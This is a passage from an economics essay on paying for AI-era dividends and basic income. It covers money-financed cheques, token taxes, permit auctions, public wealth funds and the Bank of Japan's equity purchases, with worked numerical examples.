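Several economists have nevertheless defended money-financed transfers under certain conditions. In 2016, Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, described a scheme for a deep slump in which interest rates are already at zero and Congress won't borrow more. The Federal Reserve would decide how much money to create, so that politicians couldn't create it at will, and would put it in a special Treasury account. Congress would decide how to spend it.

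Bernanke expected this to work better than borrowing because households would not save their cheques in expectation of later taxes, and because they would expect slightly higher inflation, which makes saving less attractive. He recognised the difficulty with interest on reserves and suggested a permanent levy on banks to cover the interest. That levy is a tax, so somebody would still pay, as Borio and colleagues would argue.

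Jordi Galí, a Spanish economist, compared the two kinds of financing in a 2020 paper, using a standard model in which prices adjust slowly. In the model, a tax cut paid for with new money raises output much more than one paid for with debt. The gap is far smaller when interest rates are at zero, because money and short-term bonds are then almost the same thing. So new money makes the most difference in normal times, when it is least needed. The size of the gap also depends on the model's assumption that people save all of a debt-financed tax cut to pay future taxes, whereas recipients of the pandemic cheques spent about 40% of theirs within a few months.

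A third option is to buy bonds without sending cheques. In *Macroeconomic and Fiscal Consequences of Quantitative Easing*, Adrian, Erceg and colleagues (2026) find that QE raises output and inflation considerably in a deep slump, when the central bank would like to push rates well below zero. It can also reduce public debt substantially, presumably because incomes and tax revenue recover, whereas extra government spending or tax cuts raise the debt. In a mild slump they advise more caution, because QE could overheat the economy and leave the central bank with large losses.

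QE looks better than cheques if only public debt is considered. But Adrian and colleagues compare the effects on output and public finances, not on households, and the gains from QE depend on who already owns assets. A government choosing between the two must therefore also decide how much public debt to accept in return for distributing the money equally at the start.

None of these slumps resembled the United States in 2026, but they do resemble Musk's prediction. If AI put millions of people out of work, spending collapsed while output kept growing, and prices began to fall with interest rates at zero, Bernanke's scheme would suit those conditions.

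### The $5,000 cheque

Large federal cheques became a serious political topic in 2026, though with no mention of paying for them with new money. At the Republican convention in Dallas on 9 September, President Trump promised $5,000 to every adult citizen if his party won the midterm elections. Irwin put the cost at around $1.3 trillion, and an estimate of $1.22 trillion circulated later. The three rounds of pandemic cheques cost $814 billion in total.

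Vice President Vance said that tariffs (taxes on imports) would pay for the cheques. Tariffs were bringing in about $300 billion a year, so the cheques would have used more than four years of that revenue. The government was already borrowing about $2 trillion a year and would have had to sell more bonds to cover the rest. Interest rates on its bonds were close to their highest in 19 years, although the Treasury was intervening to hold long-term rates down.

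Michael Strain, an economist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told Irwin that Trump wanted to stimulate an economy "with an existing inflation problem and without a lot of slack". He saw a real risk of faster inflation. Economists made similar predictions about prices and the deficit in CBS News' *Trump's $5,000 dividend would reignite inflation and swell the U.S. deficit*. Irwin compared the plan with the March 2021 relief law, which also sent out cheques. That law added to the inflation that followed, even though unemployment was higher then and the national debt was smaller.

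An ordinary tenant would probably not have lost from the cheques for some years. If they had pushed prices up by an extra 2%, about what Federal Reserve economists attribute to the pandemic savings, a single person who spends $30,000 a year would pay $600 a year more. The $5,000 would cover that for eight years, even if her wages never caught up. A couple with three adult children at home would do better still. A family of recent immigrants without citizenship would get no cheque and pay the higher prices from the start. Anyone who lost a job because the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in response would lose far more than $5,000.

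In a survey by The Economist and YouGov, 57% of registered voters doubted that Trump would pay the $5,000 even if Republicans kept Congress (Gioino (2026), in *Trump promised every adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress*). Earlier promises of $5,000 from government savings and $2,000 from tariffs had come to nothing. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio said he would write the necessary bill. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, so the condition was not met, and a week later no $5,000 programme existed (Williams (2026), in *What Happened to Trump's $5,000 Checks?*).

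Debate over the broader idea of a basic income continued after the election. Two weeks later, in *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, Joshua Bandoch and Kevin Corinth (2026) urged the new Democratic majority not to take it up. They said it was gaining support among technology leaders and would bring inflation back.

### What the central bank does next

How the Treasury finances a cheque matters less than it seems to, because the central bank can undo or reinforce almost any choice. If the Treasury sells bonds and the central bank buys them, a debt-financed cheque becomes a money-financed one. If the Treasury found a way to issue the money itself, the central bank could raise the interest it pays on reserves until people would rather save than spend.

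In 2026 the Federal Reserve would most likely have raised rates. Strain noted that its head had been very clear that there was an inflation problem, and Krugman argues in *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates* that hopes for AI are no reason to wait. Higher rates would undo much of the extra hiring, which matters most to low earners. They would also benefit people with large deposits and lower the prices of shares and houses. In Auclert and colleagues' model of the pandemic savings, higher rates cut the extra consumption of the bottom 80% and moved the bonds to the richest households sooner.

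The central bank might also give in to the government and buy enough bonds to hold long-term rates down. Asset prices would then stay high while inflation picked up. Homeowners with fixed-rate mortgages would gain at the expense of tenants and savers. How much of the cheque's value a tenant kept would depend on how quickly wages caught up with prices.

If AI is already pushing prices down, the central bank has the opposite problem, and Musk's idea looks much better. St Onge, in *Will AI Cause Massive Deflation?*, describes a potter who makes 10 mugs a day and sells them at $20. With a machine she can make 100 and still profit at $10. He thinks such price falls are healthy, and complains that central banks always create enough money to cancel them. Brown fears another kind of deflation, in which prices fall because people have lost their wages and cannot buy, and firms respond by sacking more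 workers. The two kinds would be hard to tell apart at first, and a central bank with a 2% inflation target would resist both.

The central bank would then create new money even without cheques, by cutting interest rates and, once they reached zero, buying bonds. In the two-good example, it needs 10% more spending to stop average prices from falling. With constant velocity, that takes 10% more money, or about $2.2 trillion in the United States. If the central bank creates this money through bond purchases, the money goes to people who sell bonds, and the gains go to whoever owns the assets that rise in price, mostly rich households in the case of shares. If the money is sent out as cheques, every adult citizen gets about $8,500, including those who own no assets. This is a better argument for Musk's cheques than his own, because it assumes only that the central bank would otherwise have created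 the money for asset owners, not that printing money is free.

The Federal Reserve has no power to send households money, so Congress would have to act each time or pass a standing law like the one Bernanke imagined. Withdrawing the money would also be harder than after QE. After QE, a central bank can sell its bonds, and the deposits disappear as buyers pay for them. After a money-financed cheque, it holds only a claim on the government, which it may be unable to sell. If inflation returns, the central bank can pay banks more interest to hold their reserves, which costs taxpayers, or require them to hold reserves without interest, which costs their customers.

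## Dividends paid from taxes and permits on AI

A government can fund cheques without creating money by collecting part of the AI windfall. It could tax what customers pay for AI, tax the profits of the companies behind it, or sell companies permits to build the machines. Some of these methods take a lot from the owners of AI and others take almost nothing, even if the cheques are the same size.

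### Where the proposals would collect

The biggest cheques appear in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a year-by-year scenario by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts AI. The nonprofit presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, governments hold back superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) until 2040, and countries cap the number of AI chips and robots they build. Companies bid for permits to build them and can trade the permits afterwards. The American government pays out most of the fees to all adults as a "Citizen's Dividend".

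Suppose a robot costs $20,000 to build and would earn its owner $50,000 over its working life, in today's money. Without a cap, companies would keep building robots until competition pushed those earnings down to about $20,000. A cap keeps the earnings at $50,000, so a company will pay up to $30,000 for a permit. The auction gives the public the part of the earnings that comes from scarcity and leaves the owner an ordinary return.

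A cap makes permits scarce and therefore valuable, but the public gains that value only if the government sells them. When the European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, governments gave most of the permits to companies for free. Power companies raised electricity prices anyway, because each permit they used was one they couldn't sell, and kept the extra money. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) recommends tradable permits for AI, with random audits and rising penalties, to send scarce computing power to its most valuable uses. Trading can do that even if the government gives the permits away.

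Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for company managers, puts the dividend at $45,000 per adult in 2032, about $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040, in 2025 dollars. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports the same amounts. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035 in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Part of the difference may come from how Hamamoto and Alexander adjust for prices, since most goods become extremely cheap in the scenario. Hamamoto says the scenario's authors are unsure of the numbers.

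A dividend of $45,000 each would cost about $12 trillion, or two-fifths of current annual US output. At $1 million each, it would cost $270 trillion, almost nine times current output. These payments are affordable in the scenario because the economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. The money would buy less land than the dollar amounts suggest, because land gets more expensive in the scenario even as manufactured goods get cheaper.

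Adults in other countries would receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and about $9,000 in 2035. An American would get 38 times as much as someone abroad in 2032 and over 100 times as much in 2035. The paper calls this a concession to political reality, not a fair division. The Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* argues for a worldwide dividend system.

A token tax collects money from buyers of AI. AI companies charge for each token a model reads or writes. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), three researchers at Oxford, argue for such a tax in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. With a 10% tax, a company that bills $1 for tokens would pay the government 10 cents. The cloud companies whose computers run the models would check the number of tokens. If they couldn't verify it from outside, they would apply an average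 rate for that type of model, and as a last resort they would examine the model's internal workings.

A 10% tax would pay every American adult $1,000 a year only if taxable AI sales reached $2.7 trillion, about 9% of current output. That will be difficult, because Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, which excludes AI that one business buys from another. A household would pay the tax on its chatbot subscription, but a company that replaces its call centre with AI agents would probably pay nothing.

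Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI safety, proposed an "AI dividend" while running for the House of Representatives as a Democrat. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* lists three funding sources: a modest token tax, stakes in leading AI companies, and tax changes that would make AI investment less attractive when it reduces work. Some of the money would go to training, education and government oversight of AI. Bores compares the plan to fire insurance. The payments would start only if AI "meaningfully displaces American workers", so officials would have to decide whether AI or an ordinary recession had caused the job losses.

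The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020 by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, relies on a promise instead of a tax. AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. That is now about $1.2 trillion a year, several times the largest profit any company has made. A company that earned $2 trillion and had pledged half of everything above the threshold would give away $400 billion, or about $50 for each person in the world. Signing costs a company almost nothing while such profits look unlikely, but once it earns them, breaking the promise could save it hundreds of billions of dollars.

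### How much there is to tax

Governments now get much of their revenue from taxes on work. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that such taxes could raise, as a share of GDP:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and $\varepsilon$ describes how strongly taxable earnings shrink when taxes rise. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the maximum is 46% of GDP if workers receive 60% of all income, 26% if they receive 30%, and under 10% if they receive 10%. If AI shifts income to owners of capital, a government that wants to pay larger dividends will therefore need to tax something other than work.

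Nayebi's *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) estimates how productive AI would have to become before its profits could pay for a basic income. A basic income of 11% of GDP would cost about $3.4 trillion a year, or $12,600 per American adult. To fund it, AI profits would have to reach 73% of GDP if the public received 15% of them, or a third of GDP if the public received a third. Nayebi calculates that raising the public's share from 15% to 33% would roughly halve the productivity AI needs, to about three times that of existing automation.

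The threshold is higher if AI companies compete fiercely, because competition reduces profits. A government that wants to pay a large dividend therefore has a reason to tolerate monopoly. But competition passes the gains to customers immediately through lower prices. People who buy few of the goods that AI makes cheaper would get less this way than if the gains were paid out in equal cheques.

### An equal payment and an unequal tax

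In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka use a single model to compare about a dozen ways to pay for redistribution. They conclude that a basic income does not change inequality by itself, and that the effect depends on the tax that funds it. They measure inequality by variance, which depends on how far incomes are from the average. Adding the same sum to every income leaves the dollar gaps between incomes, and therefore the variance, unchanged.

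Take a cleaner who earns $20,000 and spends all of it, and an investor who earns $100,000 from AI companies and spends half. The government pays each of them $10,000. The results depend on how it raises the $20,000:

| Source of the $20,000 | Cleaner ends with | Investor ends with | Gap | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment at all | $20,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 | 0.33 |
| Money from outside | $30,000 | $110,000 | $80,000 | 0.29 |
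| Tax on the investor's profits | $30,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 | 0.25 |
| Same tax rate on both incomes | $26,700 | $93,300 | $66,700 | 0.28 |
| Tax on spending | $24,300 | $95,700 | $71,400 | 0.30 |
| $10,000 fee for each person | $20,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 | 0.33 |

So the claim about the basic income is true of the gap in dollars but misleading about relative inequality. If the money comes from outside, the cleaner's income rises by half and the investor's by a tenth, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.33 to 0.29. Growiec and colleagues note in a footnote that the Gini would change slightly. Even the variance falls if each income is first divided by the average, as in their own equations. But they are right that the tax matters. The cleaner gains $10,000 if a tax on the investor's profits funds the cheque, and less than half that if a tax on spending does.

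In their long-run scenario, AI can do all essential work, and AI software becomes so plentiful that its share of income shrinks towards zero. Chips, robots and other physical equipment become the bottleneck, and their owners receive nearly all income. A tax on this equipment would then still raise revenue, while a token tax would raise very little. In the short run, they expect a token tax to work better, because ownership of AI companies is more concentrated than ownership of capital in general.

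The prediction about token taxes depends on treating software and hardware as separate things to tax, but a token's price also covers the chips and electricity used to produce it. If chips become the scarce input, their owners will charge more, token prices will include that charge, and a percentage tax on tokens will collect part of it. The exemption for business use probably threatens the revenue more than the falling cost of software does.

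Growiec and colleagues treat the permits in *AI 2040* as a tax on capital combined with a basic income. Companies must buy the permits before they build anything, so they are harder to avoid than a tax on profits, which a company may later report elsewhere.

### Payments that leave the layoffs alone

Another question is whether a dividend affects companies' decisions. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a market in which companies replace so many workers that they damage their own sales. The following example is based on the paper's illustrative numbers.

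Seven companies sell the same product. A worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so replacing a worker saves $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the other $70 on the companies' product, so the seven companies lose $35 of sales. The company that replaced the worker loses only a seventh of this, or $5, and its rivals lose the rest.

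Automating a task also costs money, from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each company automates until that cost reaches its own gain of $65, so it automates 65% of its tasks. If the seven companies acted together, they would stop at $35 and automate 35%, and all of them would earn more. They cannot agree to hold back, because each one gains by automating more, regardless of what the others do.

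| Policy | Share of tasks each company automates | Best share for the companies together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% |
| 30% tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Payments to displaced workers that raise the recovered wage to 65% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Tax of $30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income raises a company's sales by the same amount whether or not the company lays anyone off, so it increases profit without changing layoff decisions. A profits tax doesn't change them either, because it takes the same percentage of profit whatever the company chooses, and the most profitable choice stays the same. Payments to displaced workers do affect layoffs, because those workers keep spending. Companies lay off a slightly larger share of workers, but the best share rises by more, so the excess halves from 30 percentage points to 15.

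Only the tax on automated tasks removes the excess. A permit fee would have the same effect if it added $30 to the cost of each task done by AI, but a token tax that exempts business use would miss those tasks.

The model makes basic income look much worse than the evidence warrants. Every company in it produces a fixed quantity, so when households have more to spend, the price rises and the companies collect all the extra spending as profit. In the Kenyan villages, the shops mostly sold more. The basic version of the model also leaves out that owners spend some of their profits and that wages can fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax these assumptions later in the paper and still find excess automation. The more basic problem is that AI in the main version only makes existing output cheaper. If it also cured diseases or built houses, slowing it down would deprive consumers of benefits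 that the companies' profits do not include.

### One cheque or a continuing tax

Taxes also change where a payment ends up. In Auclert and colleagues' model of the pandemic savings, a one-off payment of $100 trickles up until the top 1% holds all of it. AI could speed this up. Suppose it cuts the bottom 80%'s share of income from 47% to 30% and raises the top 1%'s share from 15% to 32%, while the next 19% keep 38%. The table shows what happens to the $100, with and without a tax on half of the extra income that the payment brings the top 1%:

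| | Time for half of the money outside the top 1% to reach it or the taxman | Extra consumption, bottom 80% | Extra consumption, next 19% | Top 1% ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's income shares | 15 quarters | $342 | $258 | $100 |
| AI's income shares | 8 quarters | $144 | $137 | $100 |
| Today's shares, tax used to retire debt | 15 quarters | $342 | $258 | $55 |
| Today's shares, tax paid to bottom 80% | 28 quarters | $714 | $486 | $100 |
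| AI's shares, tax paid to bottom 80% | 14 quarters | $319 | $244 | $100 |

The times are long-run rates, and those in the fourth and fifth rows account for the tax being returned as payments. With AI's income shares, the top 1% collects 32 cents of every dollar spent, so the money changes hands fewer times before reaching them. The same cheque raises the consumption of the bottom 80% by less than half as much.

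Using the tax to retire government debt leaves fewer bonds at the end and almost halves what the top 1% ends up with, without reducing anyone else's consumption. Paying the tax to the bottom 80% instead doubles the consumption of everyone outside the top 1%, but it does not change the final distribution of wealth because some of the money still flows upwards in every round. When AI's income shares are combined with the tax paid to the bottom 80%, the result is almost the same as with today's income shares and no tax. In this model, a tax on half of the top group's extra income is therefore about enough to offset such a shift in income shares.

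A tax that continues year after year has a larger effect. Suppose the government takes $25 from the top 1% every quarter and pays it to the bottom 80%. The other groups' savings and spending grow until the top 1% earns back $25 a quarter from their purchases, and the same money then circulates for as long as the tax lasts. The bottom 80% consumes an extra $103 a quarter. The top 1% ends up with $486 less wealth than it would otherwise have had, whereas a one-off cheque leaves it with more. With AI's income shares, the extra consumption is only $48, so the tax would have to be about twice as high for the same effect.

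These amounts assume plenty of idle capacity and a central bank that never raises real interest rates. The top 1% in this model would have saved the money, so taxing them frees no goods or workers, contrary to Widerquist's argument that taxing the rich makes room for everyone else's spending. If the economy were already at full capacity, such a dividend could raise prices much as a debt-financed one would. In reality, rich people cut their spending somewhat when their taxes rise, but probably by less than poorer people raise theirs when they get the money.

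### How owners can escape the tax

All of this assumes that the owners pay, but they can move their capital to other countries. Suppose a data centre costing $1 billion can earn its owners $100 million a year after tax in many countries. If one country introduces a 30% tax on profits, a data centre there must earn $143 million a year before tax to be worth building. Companies will build elsewhere until scarcity raises the price of computing in that country enough for a data centre to earn this. Local customers then pay the extra $43 million, and the owners bear none of the tax.

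Benzell and Ye's *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (2024) models how AI affects incomes and government budgets in a world economy with several regions and overlapping generations. Growiec and colleagues cite it for the point that a basic income would probably need international coordination, because owners would otherwise have a reason to move their capital abroad. Multinational companies can also report profits in a low-tax country without moving machines there, by transferring ownership of their software to a subsidiary.

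The United States could resist this better than most countries, since AI companies want to be near American customers, engineers and capital. In *AI 2040* the problem largely disappears because the cap applies worldwide and inspectors monitor the data centres. But Hamamoto reports that five of its authors put the chance of the plan happening at only 3% to 15%.

Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, and power meters already measure electricity use. Growiec and colleagues mention taxes on land and electricity, but they also report an estimate that income from natural resources is less than 5% of all income. At that share, even a very high tax on natural resources could not fund payments close to the size of those in *AI 2040*.

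A token tax is charged where the customer is, so AI companies cannot avoid it by moving their computers, and countries that host no AI companies can collect it too. But customers may pay it. If several companies sell similar models at close to cost, they cannot absorb a 10% tax and will raise prices by about 10%. Suppose one household spends $1,000 a year on AI and another spends $100, so they pay $100 and $10 in tax. If the government splits the $110 equally, the second household gains $45 and the first loses $45. This is still progressive if richer people use more AI, but the AI companies' shareholders lose only through any drop in sales caused by the higher price. A company with little competition and large profit margins would bear more of the tax itself. Irwin and colleagues leave the size of this effect as a question for economic modelling.

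Permits have a different weakness in that they enrich anyone who already owns the machines. In the robot example, a company that built 1,000 robots for $20,000 each before the cap gains $30 million without buying a permit, because the cap keeps robots scarce and raises the value of each one to $50,000. Without the cap, competitors would have built more robots and kept the value near $20,000. Companies that expect a cap would also rush to build before it starts.

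The government could prevent this by requiring permits to *operate* chips and robots, including old ones, and renting out the permits by the year. It would then also capture later increases in the permits' value, which would go to the holders if the permits were sold once. The loophole matters most at the start, because chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, and old machines would soon be a small part of the total in an economy that builds as fast as the one in *AI 2040*.

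### Who gets the payment, and how it grows

A budget of $270 billion pays every American adult $1,000. If 10 million people have lost their jobs to AI, the same budget could instead pay each of them $27,000. Targeting gives far more to the people with the largest losses, keeps their spending up, and pushes up rents less because most tenants' incomes stay the same.

Deciding who qualifies is difficult. An employer can blame AI for a layoff that it would have made anyway. A graduate may be unable to start a career because AI does the junior work, even though they never lost a job. A payment that stops when someone finds work also gives them less reason to look, although this matters less if there are few jobs to find. Replacing a fixed share of lost wages pays a programmer more than a cleaner, so payments become less equal as they follow losses more closely.

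Equal payments avoid these judgments, and they waste less money than they seem to because a tax can take the money back from people who don't need it. In the example of the cleaner and the investor, the investor receives $10,000 and pays $20,000. Paying $10,000 to the cleaner alone, funded by the investor, would leave both with the same incomes. But equal payments need a tax that reaches the investor, and the government has to collect twice as much. A reasonable compromise would be a small equal payment to everyone from the start, plus generous unemployment benefits that don't depend on what caused the layoff.

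Whether the payment rises only with inflation or grows with output matters more if growth is fast. A payment of $10,000 per adult is now about 9% of American output. If output grows by 10% a year for a decade and the payment rises only with inflation, its share falls to about 3%. Recipients are no poorer than before, but they fall behind the owners of AI companies, and land and other scarce things become harder for them to afford. If the payment grows with output, it reaches about $26,000 in today's dollars.

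Linking the payment to AI revenue gives better insurance than linking it to total output. Suppose a worker earns $60,000. If AI disappoints, she keeps her wage and receives a $1,000 dividend, for a total of $61,000. If AI takes off, her wage falls by half and the dividend grows to $25,000, for a total of $55,000. A fixed dividend of $5,000 would leave her with $65,000 in the first case and $35,000 in the second.

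Permit fees would make such a dividend unstable, because a permit is worth the difference between what a machine earns and what it costs. If the robot's expected earnings fell by 30%, from $50,000 to $35,000, while its cost stayed at $20,000, the price of a permit would fall by half, from $30,000 to $15,000. Companies would probably also buy fewer permits. Households could lose much of their dividend just as some of them lost their jobs in an AI slump. The government could save part of the fees in good years to pay a minimum dividend in bad ones, but it would have to start saving well before people depended on the money.

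A later government can change any payment formula. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. Irwin and colleagues worry more broadly that a government that relies on AI revenue instead of taxes on workers has less reason to care what citizens want. They compare it with states that rely on oil. The comparison fits Venezuela better than Saudi Arabia, where most citizens are far from poor, but Saudi rulers, too, decide how much of the oil money citizens receive.

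## Ownership stakes in place of cheques

Cheques don't change who owns the AI companies, however the government funds them. In Auclert and colleagues' model of the pandemic savings, money gradually ends up with the people who spend the least of it, who are mostly people who already own a lot. One response is to make everyone an owner through a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or to the state budget. Like the rich savers in the model, the fund would keep its assets, and it would pay out only what they earn.

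A $1,000 stake that earns 4% a year after inflation pays its owner $40 a year. After 25 years it has paid out as much as a $1,000 cheque, and the owner still has the stake.

People could use their cheques to buy ownership stakes, but poorer people mostly don't. An experiment partly funded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. Bartik and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients spent about $300 a month more than a comparison group. They built up slightly more savings but also more debt, and their net worth hardly changed.

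### Altman's move from income to ownership

Altman (2021) had already proposed an American Equity Fund rather than a plain basic income. Each year the fund would take 2.5% of the value of large companies, paid in new shares, and 2.5% of the value of private land, paid in dollars. Each adult citizen would receive both shares and dollars. Altman assumed that company and land values would double in a decade and that the taxes would lower them by 15%, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that amount comes to about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults.

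Sam Altman later suggested "universal basic compute", giving everyone a share of the computing power that runs AI, according to TechSpot. He has since said that he no longer believes in basic income as much as he did. Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes him as now preferring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a version of this, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. The passage, which Gardels quotes at length in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, leaves the hardest question, where the money would come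 from, for policymakers and AI companies to work out together. The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

By June there were two rival proposals for public stakes in AI companies, one voluntary and one compulsory. OpenAI discussed the voluntary one with the Trump administration. AI companies would donate between 1% and 5% of their shares, though the government would probably need Congress's permission to hold them (Fortune (2026)). Moon (2026) reported that the latest figure was 5% from every leading company. The compulsory proposal is a bill from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, that would take half of the stock of the largest AI companies in a one-off tax. Altman met Sanders and supports public ownership, but he rejects 50% (Cappelletti and Kim (2026)).

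The two proposals differ enormously in size. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, values OpenAI at $850 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each American would get about $6 a year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) applies the same payout rate to $7 trillion and gets just over $1,000 each.

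### Cash or capital

Under universal basic capital, the government gives people shares or other assets to live off, instead of paying them an income. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, compare it with other ways of sharing the gains once AI and robots can do nearly all work. They rank the options by how much control citizens get over the machines that produce the income. Under basic income, citizens' only control is their vote in elections. A state fund can also vote as a shareholder, and it receives dividends even if a company it owns shares in moves abroad. With universal basic capital, citizens hold the shareholder votes and collect the dividends themselves.

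Their case for control is political. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because the rich needed workers who could go on strike. If nobody needs workers, a government that stops sending cheques has less to fear. In the scheme at the far end of their ranking, citizens own equipment with an off switch, which would give them back something like the power to strike.

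Trammell and Ho also reply that rich countries have supported the old and the disabled for decades without needing their labour. And even if control is valuable, the government could send cash and let people buy voting shares. They see three possible reasons for giving people shares directly: people may save too little, concentrated ownership may harm everyone else by giving a few people too much power, and a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

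The political case for giving people shares is weaker than it looks. Small shareholders rarely control anything. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes with less than a sixth of the shares. Property rights also depend on the state, and a government willing to cancel cash payments could tax or seize the shares too. That might be harder, though, because people would already own the shares and the same laws protect the property of the rich.

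### How the fund gets its shares

A government that wants a $100 billion stake in AI companies can buy it or take it. Suppose the companies have 20 billion shares worth $100 each, or $2 trillion in total. The table shows who gains, ignoring interest and dividends. The public's position is the value of its stake minus what the government spent.

| How the government gets the stake (gains in billions of dollars) | Existing owners | Public, at first | Public, if share prices then double | Public, if they then halve |
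|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys existing shares, price doesn't move | 0 | 0 | +100 | −50 |
| Buys existing shares, price rises 5% and stays there | +100 | 0 | +100 | −50 |
| Buys new shares from the companies | 0 | 0 | +100 | −50 |
| Receives new shares as a tax or gift | −100 | +100 | +200 | +50 |

When the fund buys existing shares, it pays the current owners in full. If the purchases also push up the price, those owners gain as much as the government spends, and the public gains nothing. If the price later falls back to $100, the fund loses about $5 billion, which goes to the owners who sold to it. Quantitative easing works the same way, but with bonds instead of shares.

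When the fund buys new shares, the $100 billion goes to the companies, which can build data centres with it. The existing owners hold a smaller share of companies that are worth more, so they neither gain nor lose.

A tax paid in shares works differently because the companies get nothing in return. They issue about 1.05 billion new shares to the fund, the price falls to $95, and the existing owners lose the $100 billion that the public gains. If AI companies have the same owners as American shares in general, the top 1% lose about $51 billion and the bottom half lose $0.6 billion. An equal stake for everyone gives the bottom half $50 billion.

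When the public buys a stake in AI companies, it gains only if those companies do better than investors expect, because the price already includes the expected success. Norway's state fund bought foreign shares for years at rising prices, and by Fagereng and colleagues' measure the Norwegian state lost.

A government can also ask for shares in return for help. In 2025 the American government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants, most of which it had already promised. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that any firm receiving large research grants, public computing power or government contracts hand over 1% to 5% of its equity.

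Under Altman's yearly 2.5% share tax, existing owners would hold 78% of a company after ten years and half after 28. Investors would anticipate this dilution, so share prices would fall as soon as they expected the tax. With a 4% interest rate, the share in the Norwegian example that pays $4 a year is worth $100, but it would be worth only about $62 if new shares diluted it by 2.5% every year for ever. Altman's assumed 15% fall in share prices is right only if investors expect the tax to end after about eight years. A larger fall would move more wealth to the public at once, but it would also make the yearly payments smaller than he calculated and give companies more reason to avoid the tax. Altman mentions that they might move abroad, stay private or pay out money instead of investing it.

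### Japan's central bank and the stock market

The Bank of Japan has tried the first method on a large scale. Between December 2010 and March 2024 it used new money to buy exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Its purchases exceeded 5% of the total value of the Japanese stock market, according to *Bank of Japan's ETF purchase program and equity risk premium* (Katagiri, Shino and Takahashi, 2025).

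The funds that the Bank bought held companies in different proportions, so Katagiri and colleagues could compare shares it bought heavily with shares it barely bought. Prices rose on the days of the purchases. The Bank also tended to buy when the market was falling, which made shares less risky to hold, so investors accepted a lower return on them. In the price formula, $r$ fell and profits did not change.

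*Evaluating the Financial Market Function in Prewar Japan using a Time-Varying Parameter* (2020) cites an estimate by Harada and Okimoto that the purchases had raised the Nikkei 225, an index of large Japanese companies, by around 20% by October 2017. The Bank had spent roughly ¥16 trillion by then. The companies in the index were worth about ¥400 trillion, so a 20% rise would have given their owners around ¥65 trillion, four times what the Bank spent. This is close to Gabaix and Koijen's estimate that each dollar of new money put into US shares raises the market's value by about five dollars.

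The purchases probably had less effect over time because fund managers lent out the shares they held for the Bank, and investors who expected prices to fall borrowed and sold them. Finadium's *BIS research*, a summary of a study for the Bank for International Settlements, reports this finding.

Most Japanese people owned too few shares to gain much. In the stock exchanges' surveys, foreign investors hold around 30% of Japanese shares by value and individuals hold less than a fifth. Even after years of rising prices, households kept 47% of their financial assets in cash and deposits in March 2026 and 17% in shares, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Household Financial Assets Grow 7 Pct in 1st Quarter* (2026).

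The Japanese state did very well, though. The ETFs cost ¥37.1 trillion and showed an unrealised profit of ¥46.0 trillion in September 2025 (Inoue, in *BOJ’s JGB Unrealized Loss Rises To JPY32.8 Tlrn*). The profit is about ¥370,000, or $2,400, for each person in Japan. On average, someone who sold the Bank ¥100 of ETFs gave up an asset worth ¥224 by that date. So existing owners gained from the purchases, and the public gained from the later rise in prices, much of which had other causes, such as higher company profits. The Bank bought when Japanese shares were cheap, so there is no reason to expect the same result from a fund that buys AI shares after their long rise.

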